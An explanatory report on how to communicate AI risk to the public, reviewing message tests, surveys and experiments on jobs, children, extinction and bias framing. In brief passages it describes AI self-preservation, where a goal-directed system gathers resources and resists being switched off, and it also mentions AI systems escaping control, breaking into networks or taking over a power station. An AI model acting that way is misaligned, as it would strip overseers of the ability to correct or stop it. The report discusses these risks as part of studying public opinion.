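American companies seem to be hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do, such as writing software or answering customers. In payroll records covering several million workers, the number of young people in such jobs fell by about 11% between late 2022 and mid-2026, while the number in jobs that AI is less able to do grew by about 10%. AI may be part of the reason, but researchers can't yet say how much. More experienced workers haven't fallen behind in the same way, and national unemployment is low, at 4%. The head of one AI company warned in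 2025 that half of junior office jobs could disappear by 2030. That hasn't happened, and nobody knows whether it will. Researchers at Stanford update the payroll figures every month, so you can check whether the gap is growing.

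## A test of eighteen messages about AI risk, October 2025

A **message test**, which compares how people respond to different wordings or themes, can help campaigners decide what to mention first when warning the public about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 people in the United States short messages about AI risk to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

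The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were as similar in length as possible, so that none would win just because it had room for more detail. In one of the mental health messages, a speaker complains that AI "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real".

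The respondents came from five online survey panels. The team weighted their answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, so people from under-represented groups counted for more.

### How maximum difference scaling works

When researchers ask people to rate messages out of ten, many give high marks to everything. Ranking all 18 messages in order would be tiring, and few people have a firm view on which should come ninth. **Maximum difference scaling**, or MaxDiff, avoids both problems by having people choose from a few messages at a time:

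1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. The respondent picks the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
3. The respondent does this 15 times, with a new random set each time.
4. The researchers count how often people picked each message as best and as worst.

Picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible comparisons between them. If a respondent sees messages A, B, C and D, and picks A as best and D as worst, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. After 15 questions, each respondent has made 75 comparisons.

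The 1,063 respondents saw 63,780 messages in all (1,063 × 15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. Each respondent saw a given message only three or four times, so the results are much more reliable for the whole sample than for one person.

The simplest way to turn the choices into a score is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

The counts below are invented to show how this works.

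| Message | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,416 | 531 | +0.25 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 177 | 177 | 0 |
| D | 3,540 | 531 | 1,239 | −0.20 |

A message picked as best every time it was shown would score +1, and one picked as worst every time would score −1. If everyone chose at random, each message would be picked as best a quarter of the time and worst a quarter of the time, and would score about zero. With this many showings, random choices would rarely produce a score more than about 0.02 from zero, if each choice were independent of the others.

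Messages B and C both score zero, but half of the people who see B pick it as either best or worst, while hardly anyone has a strong opinion about C. A campaigner might want to send B to the people who like it and drop C, so the spread of responses matters as well as the average.

The scores are also relative. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 messages' scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are. If the team had replaced the three extinction messages with three strong new ones about jobs, the original jobs messages would have won less often and their scores would have fallen, even though nobody cared less about jobs. A respondent who finds all four messages alarming still has to call one the least compelling, so a low score is poor evidence that a message leaves people unmoved.

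### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Jobs came first when Trippenbach and colleagues averaged the scores by theme, and existential risk came last. The order varied between groups of respondents.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did notably well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | People aged 65 and over with adult children, and women |
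| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Picked as worst more often than best | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Picked as worst more often than best | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and high living costs in the United States probably helped the jobs messages. The messages about children also appealed to people without children, who ranked the theme second. In focus groups, participants kept bringing up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, another American teenager who died by suicide after long involvement with a chatbot.

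The paper's summary calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. In the detailed findings, extinction came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among the youngest adults. That exception may be due to chance. If one respondent in eight was aged 18 to 24, the group had about 130 people, who saw each message about 430 times between them. The margin of error would be nearly three times as wide as for the full sample.

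Trippenbach and colleagues also compared styles. Some messages stated a risk plainly, while others appealed to common beliefs or told a small story. Plain statements worked best for messages about jobs and children. But the team concluded that theme mattered more than style, because messages about jobs and children beat those on other themes in every style.

The therapist message is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. It accounts for all of the mental health theme's negative score, since the other two messages averaged zero. Without it, mental health would have finished above inequality. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a subject, and a different writer might have produced a better story about a chatbot and a worse one about a job.

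The jobs result has a more practical weakness. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. An accountant who fears being replaced by software may respond to a message about jobs by signing up for an evening course, which puts no pressure on a government.

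People may also see AI as mainly a threat to others. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects but somewhat less concerned about their own jobs. A campaign that leads with jobs probably has to explain what a government could do about them, because many listeners will not make that connection on their own.

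### Choosing a message and acting on it

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action from the general public", but their test measured only which messages people preferred when they had to choose, not concern or action. People are often wrong about what would get them to act. To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers have to randomly assign people different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. If they also want to know whether the message leads to action, they have to offer people something real to do.

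Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed an experiment of this kind in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding application on Manifund. Most people tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI and want stronger regulation, but few join a campaign. The researchers called this the "mobilization gap" and wanted to explain it. They planned to measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition.

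*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, reports on the lab's trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on each. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are relative, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

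More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence of action than a preference between messages. That figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded them. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were more willing to act on harms that are happening now and on harms to others, especially those they feel responsible for.

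Extinction came last in two studies that used different methods in two countries, so its low rank is the most secure finding of the October test. The first-place rank of jobs is less secure, because jobs did much worse in Britain and ranked below the environment, which was not among the American themes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a European survey in which more than 60% of people viewed AI and robots at work positively. They also note that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe, which might make a message about jobs less urgent there.

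The October test ranked only the themes it included, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were not among them. Those three came out well ahead of the rest when Clearer Thinking, a project that publishes psychological research, asked Americans about 16 AI concerns. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern in that survey.

The ranking can also change with the question. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. The network inferred from this that warfare was the issue most likely to start a protest movement. But the environment ranked first when the lab measured willingness to act, so the harm that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on.

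Advocates ran the October test. Two are from the Seismic Foundation, one works at the campaign agency Blue State, and one works at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They needed a theme that would win public support, and their paper on the test also discusses the weaknesses of extinction messages. If the people who chose the wording already expected those messages to fail, they may have unintentionally written weaker ones. But extinction warnings had first moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to come last.

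A message's popularity is also no guide to its accuracy. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF criticised a different test, by Blue Rose Research, which included a political advertisement claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. ITIF found no credible basis for that figure. A MaxDiff test would have the same weakness, because respondents choose the messages they find compelling and have no way to check whether they are true, so a false claim about jobs could easily beat an accurate one.

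The test also compared the messages against each other, while a speaker can use several in turn. The most effective narrative in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) began with current problems and ended with future ones. A warning about catastrophe might do badly alone but well after a story about something that has already happened. In October 2025, such stories were mostly about chatbots and work. The ranking might be different today, after the AI break-ins of summer 2026 and the public extinction warnings that September.

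### The five-country survey

Trippenbach and colleagues chose their themes with the help of a larger survey that the Seismic Foundation carried out in June 2025. It covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Men and better-off people were more optimistic than women and people on lower incomes, who worried more.

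AI's low rank among public problems also comes from this survey. In the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, the foundation's chief executive, Sander Volten, was more hopeful, saying that AI was already a public concern and "about to break into the mainstream". Both can be true, because people may rank AI itself low and still worry about what it does to things they rank high, such as unemployment and mental health. But the survey measured opinion only once, so it is weak evidence that concern was about to rise.

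Slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%). Among parents, 52% worried that their child might become friends with an AI system, and 69% worried that their child might have a romantic relationship with one. The foundation collected these answers before the news of Adam Raine's death.

People worried about work partly because of dignity. In the focus groups, they often talked about respect and being replaceable, even though US unemployment was only 4.2%. Trippenbach and colleagues take this to mean that people care about the quality of jobs as well as the number. If so, a message about rising unemployment may not address all of its audience's concerns, and someone who keeps a job but spends the day correcting a machine's drafts may still feel a loss because of AI.

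They also suggest that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. Wealthier people tend to trust institutions more and be more hopeful about AI, while people with less money are more likely to feel aggrieved. Across all five countries, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. This explanation fits the pattern, but the survey did not test whether distrust of institutions causes distrust of AI.

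Accounts of the survey conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the survey found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey but put the concern at around 60% and describe it as steady. The questions may have been worded differently, and neither number is safe to quote without the wording of its question.

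The foundation then looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. Respondents placed themselves on 15 scales, each between two opposing statements. Analysts combined answers that tended to go together and sorted people statistically into 20 groups with similar views. They chose five groups that were more worried about AI, or felt their jobs more exposed to it, and were also more inclined towards civic action.

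Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones, and see AI largely through its effect on their own work. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do. "World Guardians" tend to be older, richer and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare. Six in ten think there is too little regulation, the highest share of any group.

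These groups are useful for deciding whom to approach first, but the analysts selected them partly because their members already vote, sign petitions or otherwise take part in politics. Their readiness to act is therefore no evidence that a message about AI would make them more active, or that it would work on less political people.

### From everyday harms to catastrophic risk

Jobs and children are a roundabout subject for campaigners whose main worry is extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues justify the detour with a **spillover** argument, in which concern about present harms produces rules that also reduce catastrophic risk:

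1. People learn about a harm that is already happening, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.
2. AI rises in the list of problems that voters care about.
3. Politicians respond with rules on safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, transparency and protection for whistleblowers.
4. The same rules, and the institutions that enforce them, also help to prevent catastrophes.

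They compare this to environmental policy. Air quality, wildlife and energy security were once separate concerns that in time became one political cause called "the environment". They warn that the comparison is a "heuristic, not a prediction".

The last step is the hardest to establish. Suppose a government requires an independent audit before a company offers a chatbot to children. Auditors would need access to the system, qualified staff and the power to delay its release, and a later law could use these to deal with greater dangers. But the tests would be different. Auditors might check whether a chatbot is safe for children by posing as unhappy teenagers and reading its replies. They would need biologists to check whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon. They would have to watch what a system does with access to a computer network to check whether it might escape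 human control. A system could pass the first test and fail the other two, and a law about children's chatbots might not cover a system that a company uses only internally.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the process could stall well before that. Politicians might settle for age limits, parental controls, content warnings or a symbolic ban, which could calm the public without creating any wider ability to oversee AI. Companies might also resist by calling the subject a moral panic. To avoid this, campaigners would have to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules, and keep pressing after their first success. This would be a lot to ask of parents who joined to protect their children and have already won an age limit.

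Past campaigns give some reason for doubt. Social Change Lab, writing for Waging Nonviolence (2025), described how protests against particular uses of AI, such as police facial recognition, won local bans but remained separate. Unlike climate campaigners, AI campaigners had not turned scattered complaints into a global demand.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a more encouraging precedent, the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful content on Instagram. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which went far beyond one platform or one kind of content, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. This is good evidence that a single harm can lead to a broad law that keeps growing. But the law has grown only to cover more kinds of online harm, which is still a long way from preventing a catastrophe.

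In California, which may seem a closer match, lawmakers were working on catastrophic risk before they passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. The year before, the governor had vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing before release. In the same session as the chatbot law, lawmakers passed a weaker bill that required the leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The timing of the two 2025 laws may therefore be a coincidence.

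Trippenbach and colleagues go further and call public mobilisation around everyday harms "necessary", arguing that politicians will not otherwise stand up to powerful companies. That is probably too strong, because public pressure is not the only way to win politicians' support. More than a hundred British parliamentarians have publicly backed AI safety measures after a small campaign group, ControlAI, put the extinction argument to them directly. Public pressure may still decide whether such support becomes law and survives lobbying.

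The LessWrong post calls the overlap between rules for everyday harms and rules for catastrophic risk its least proven claim. Stronger evidence would be a case in which lawmakers created a power because of a harm to children or workers, and a regulator then used it to stop a company from releasing a catastrophically dangerous system. None of the post's examples shows this.

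## Experiments with headlines, stories and explanations

Researchers have run randomised experiments on news headlines about AI, short stories about its victims, and plain explanations of how it works. Because they assign the texts at random, a difference between groups' answers comes from either the text or luck, and large samples make luck an unlikely explanation. These experiments mostly measured opinion and understanding, so they provide little evidence about action. Unlike a ranking of messages, though, they can show whether reading about one danger changes what people think of another.

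### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction warnings often assume that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, an idea called the **distraction hypothesis**. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature*'s editors also called "fearmongering narratives" about extinction unconstructive, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies judge large risks.

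The claim returned to the press in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that such warnings are "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI already does. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argued more mildly that people who blindly believe extinction warnings will miss real risks such as economic upheaval.

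Two months later, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick agreed that people should worry about the apocalypse, but said he had "1,000 other things" to worry about that were already going to happen. He argued that if the panic is about AI killing everyone, nobody will be able to discuss anything else. He wanted to discuss policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

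Mollick worries that the warnings distract public conversation, while Lennard suspects that they help billionaires avoid scrutiny. An experiment with ordinary readers can test whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about other problems, but it can't show what executives intend or how lawmakers spend their time.

### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments from 2024. The two political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

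Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits in up to three ways: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. Present harms included biased decisions, misinformation and job losses.

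In the June experiment, people rated present harms well above catastrophe for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact. This fits the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction placed low, although a question about the next ten years favours harms that are already happening.

The catastrophe headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table lists the effects relevant to the distraction hypothesis.

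| What people rated after reading catastrophe headlines | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
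| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, and each had a one in 20 chance of passing its test by luck, they should expect three or four to appear true by chance. Correcting for the number of tests sets a stricter standard for each result.

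Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, though only one is clearly above zero. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the figures would be negative. The results hint that worry about AI spreads from one danger to another.

The exception came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because a biased hiring decision seemed small compared with the end of humanity. The drop didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so any distraction from catastrophe headlines probably lowered the perceived impact of present harms by no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

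A more recent experiment had a similar result. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of one group of 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. The data were about seven times more probable if the group's views on whether AI would replace human workers had stayed the same than if they had changed (a Bayes factor of about seven).

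This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those questions mainly covered predictions and preferences about doctors and teachers, not how much people worried about jobs. The same readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. This loss of confidence could be awkward for campaigners, because they usually ask for mandatory safety testing.

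The headline experiments also made it easy to worry about present harms and extinction at once. Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about present harms, which reminded them of those harms, and participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten. But someone with ten minutes to read the news has to choose which article to read. Participants also saw five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas a wave of news coverage about extinction can last for weeks.

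In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that debate about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drops that qualification and treats the experiments as proof that the claim that such debate distracts people "simply is not true".

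### Budgets, newspapers and lawmakers' time

Readers can become more worried about everything at once, but the time and money available to address their worries are limited. Suppose a legislature sets aside ten days a year for hearings on AI. If it uses four of them for extinction, six are left for everything else, even if voters are as worried about biased decisions as ever. But extinction warnings might persuade the legislature to hold 20 days of hearings, which could leave more time for bias than before. To find out which happens, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and articles, and estimate what the numbers would have been without the warnings.

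Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, address this institutional side of the hypothesis. They reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation;
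   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

They then ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

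Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. More money could also pay for work on present harms.

AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Talk of catastrophe therefore doesn't explain business leaders' access to politicians. Academics and civil society groups also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives who push for self-regulation might well distract from present harms, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute that to ordinary commercial interest.

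They found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. A company that used talk of extinction to distract from present harms would also risk frightening voters into demanding more regulation now.

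In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

The second premise is that when one problem gains attention, another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator worried about present harms might spend money on removing biased and toxic material from training data, while one worried about extinction might think this does little good. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

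Their case against the first premise is stronger than their case against the conclusion. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew while extinction warnings became more common. But interest in everything about AI grew after ChatGPT. In a hypothetical example, newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI, 80 of them about present harms, and a year later publish 300, 120 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 80% to 40%. Whether that reflects distraction or just growth in AI coverage depends on what editors would otherwise have printed.

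The Californian example has a similar gap, because the catastrophic-risk bill was vetoed only after lawmakers had spent months on it. In 2025 they passed both a law on companion chatbots and a weaker law on catastrophic risk, so work on one subject did not prevent legislation on the other. The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain is the clearest case of officials putting extinction first. Swoboda and colleagues argue that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, but this explanation accepts that the summit did put extinction first. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development.

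*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares press coverage with the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks drawn largely from academic papers. Journalists gave more emphasis to tangible social harms, such as economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation. Misuse ranked second in the news and third in the papers, while misinformation, which ranked seventh in the papers, was more prominent in the news. Extinction evidently did not dominate the news at that point, but the comparison predates the coverage that Lennard and Mollick complained about.

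Lennard's suspicion about motives needs separate evidence. An executive might warn of extinction hoping to avoid questions about a data centre and still be asked them, or might be sincere and distract people by accident. A motive to distract is a reason to check whether people were distracted, but it doesn't show that they were.

### One victim or many

Present harms have an advantage over catastrophes in storytelling because they have happened to particular people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that Tabi Ward led a study of this for an honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

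The researchers wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions. One followed a single victim, while the other gave statistics on how many people the problem affected. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited them so that the versions matched in length and tone. Each participant rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

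Concern rose after both versions, but it rose 0.06 points more on the study's scale of concern after the version with a single victim. If the two versions worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real, though very small. Telling a story about AI at all may matter more than whether the story has one victim or many.

Ward and the other researchers attribute the difference to vividness. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. Whether the risk felt controllable made almost no difference. A caption in the original post gives the opposite result, that the stories about individuals were less vivid. This is almost certainly a mistake, because it would mean that vivid stories make people less concerned, which contradicts both the main text and the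 study's advice to communicators.

Vividness is still only a likely explanation. The researchers randomly assigned who read about one victim, but they didn't control how vivid each reader found the story. Some readers might have worried for another reason and called the story vivid because they were worried.

The study belongs to a long line of research on the **identifiable victim effect**, the tendency to respond more strongly to one particular person in need than to a large number of people. Psychologists usually measure it with donations, and recent replications of those studies have found little or no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, covers a well-known 2007 donation study that Maier and colleagues repeated in 2024. In their replication, whether the victim was identifiable explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in participants'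 responses, and quite possibly none. A replication of a 2005 experiment, with 2,003 American participants, also found no sign that people would give more to a single identified victim. These results don't overturn Ward's, since concern about AI is a different outcome from a donation, but they make it unwise to expect a large effect from identifying a victim.

Extinction is a harder problem because it has no identifiable victim. It hasn't happened, so journalists have no victim's family to interview. If it did happen, it would happen to everyone, and a story about one person would leave out the scale that makes it worse than other disasters.

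A communicator can describe one victim of something that might happen on the way to extinction. The most compelling story in Ward's study described a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. Unlike the other stories, it was set in the future and did not come from a news report. So an invented victim can hold people's attention. But a story about one poisoning gives readers no reason to think that AI could poison everybody, and a communicator who doesn't say that the victim is fictional is misleading the audience.

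One reader of the LessWrong post doubted that the advice would work for extinction, because specific scenarios seem to backfire. Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed a related problem with their personalised stories about future policies. Details made a scenario more vivid but also gave readers something to dispute. If a story has an AI system take over a power station in Ohio, a listener who knows about power stations may object that the controls don't work that way and dismiss the rest. But the general argument could be true even if that story is impossible.

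### Explaining how AI causes harm

People can worry about AI without understanding how it harms anyone. The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to explain social issues, looked for wording that would help them understand. By its own count, it tested definitions, metaphors, examples and moral values on 8,255 Americans. It published the results in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

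Most of the evidence comes from three online surveys of 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing, then asked everyone questions about AI. They also ran a pilot survey of 250 people, interviewed 100, and held six discussion groups of six people. ChatGPT came out during the survey period, and the report appeared more than three years after the last survey.

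#### Definitions

The institute recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". In the pilot, people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions along these lines, and answered the same questions again. Their understanding improved on average, although only 21% said it had changed. Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions twice.

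The definition gave people a basis for understanding that AI can be biased, although it didn't teach them that. Once they knew that AI depends on data, a communicator could explain where the data come from.

A longer version adds that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". In the discussion groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI would take over society, and they began to talk about AI as something people control. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success, because it wants people to set aside "unrealized dystopian concerns" and discuss injustice.

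The reassurance is misleading, though, because the usual argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on consciousness. As Swoboda and colleagues explain it, a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. A system could do this without being aware of anything. Someone who stops worrying about a takeover because AI isn't conscious has changed their mind for a bad reason, even if no takeover ever happens.

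#### Metaphors and human involvement

The institute's preferred metaphors compare AI to sound. AI "echoes" the biases in its training data and "amplifies" them when institutions use it to make many decisions quickly. In early interviews, the researchers also tried comparing AI to steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood. Other messages explained how people choose and clean the data, design and test the system, and interpret the results.

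These are the main survey results, compared with people who read nothing.

| Message | Belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (marginal) |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not clear) |
| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
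| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% (one marginal) |

The echo metaphor worked only when it came with an explanation of who benefits. "AI echoes bias" doesn't specify whose bias it is, and the institute found that people readily blame individual programmers or users. In the version about power, a few people control the technology and it reflects their interests.

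All of these differences are modest, and some may be due to luck, because the surveys tested 32 messages on several outcomes each. With about 225 people per message, the surveys could detect only fairly large differences, and those they did detect are likely to overstate the true effect. The control group read nothing, so part of the benefit could come from reading anything about AI.

The surveys tested moral values including justice, fairness and rights. Of these, the FrameWorks Institute recommends justice, the idea that everyone deserves fair treatment regardless of background. It says the message about justice helped people see how biased AI harms poor communities and people of colour, but it published no figure for the size of the effect.

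#### Examples that explain a mechanism

The discussion groups responded well to specific cases, and the best of these explain how the harm happens. In one, police use software trained on past arrests to decide where to send patrols. Officers have historically patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily and made more arrests there. The software therefore predicts more crime in those neighbourhoods, and police send still more officers, even if nobody involved intends harm.

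Another example shows how easily a concrete story can go wrong. An insurer uses past spending on health care to decide who needs extra treatment. Black families have historically spent less, so, according to the report, the software labels them "high risk" and denies them care. This is backwards, because software that treats high spending as a sign of need would pass them over for being low risk. The conclusion about unfair treatment may still hold, but a doctor in the audience could use the mistake to dismiss it. The abstract claim that "AI can discriminate in health care" would have avoided the error.

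#### Harm that people can prevent

*Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, published by the FrameWorks Institute in August 2026, turns the institute's findings into practical advice. It advises communicators not to present AI as unstoppable or its harms as inevitable, and not to leave individuals to cope on their own. It recommends naming the people and institutions that make decisions about AI and explaining what public policy could change.

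The reasoning is that people who think a harm is inevitable see no point in regulating it. Research on fear appeals also treats as central this sense of **efficacy**, the listener's belief that something can be done about a threat and that they can help do it. The surveys asked whether people thought government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI, and whether they supported particular policies. The advice is sensible, but the survey figures that the FrameWorks Institute published to support its recommendations only measure understanding, so they don't show that following it makes people more hopeful or more willing to back a law.

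Matt Shumer's essay about his job is the kind of message the institute warns against. He told readers that they were next and advised them to practise with AI and save money. He may be right about what is coming, and his advice may help, but a reader who accepts all of it has no reason to ask what an employer or a government should do differently.

The institute also tells communicators not to describe AI as if it "thinks", "decides" or "knows". Hou and colleagues tested a similar idea on 718 people. Some read articles that described AI in human-like terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same articles with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Across articles about chatbots and recommendation systems combined, the evidence suggested that the wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures of opinion, and it was inconclusive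 on the other.

Long exposure might still have an effect, and saying explicitly that AI isn't conscious may do more than changing a verb. But communicators probably don't need to spend much effort removing every "decides" from a speech.

#### From patterns to agents

The institute describes every survey message as being about understanding AI and the bias within it. None was about a graduate who can't find work, a child's conversations with a chatbot, a cyberattack or extinction. Comparing AI to an echo helps explain software that repeats the prejudice in its data, but not an AI system that breaks into a company's network, because the company's problem is what the system did.

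The definition has become dated for the same reason. In 2022, many people mainly encountered AI as systems that sorted, scored or recommended, and "identifying patterns" described these well. In 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. The system that built Shumer's app, for example, also tested and corrected it. It relied on patterns to do so, but a listener who knows only that AI finds patterns would not expect it to test and correct its own work. The institute admits that its definition leaves out technical detail. The August toolkit adds that AI uses patterns "to make predictions or support decisions", but this still leaves out taking action.

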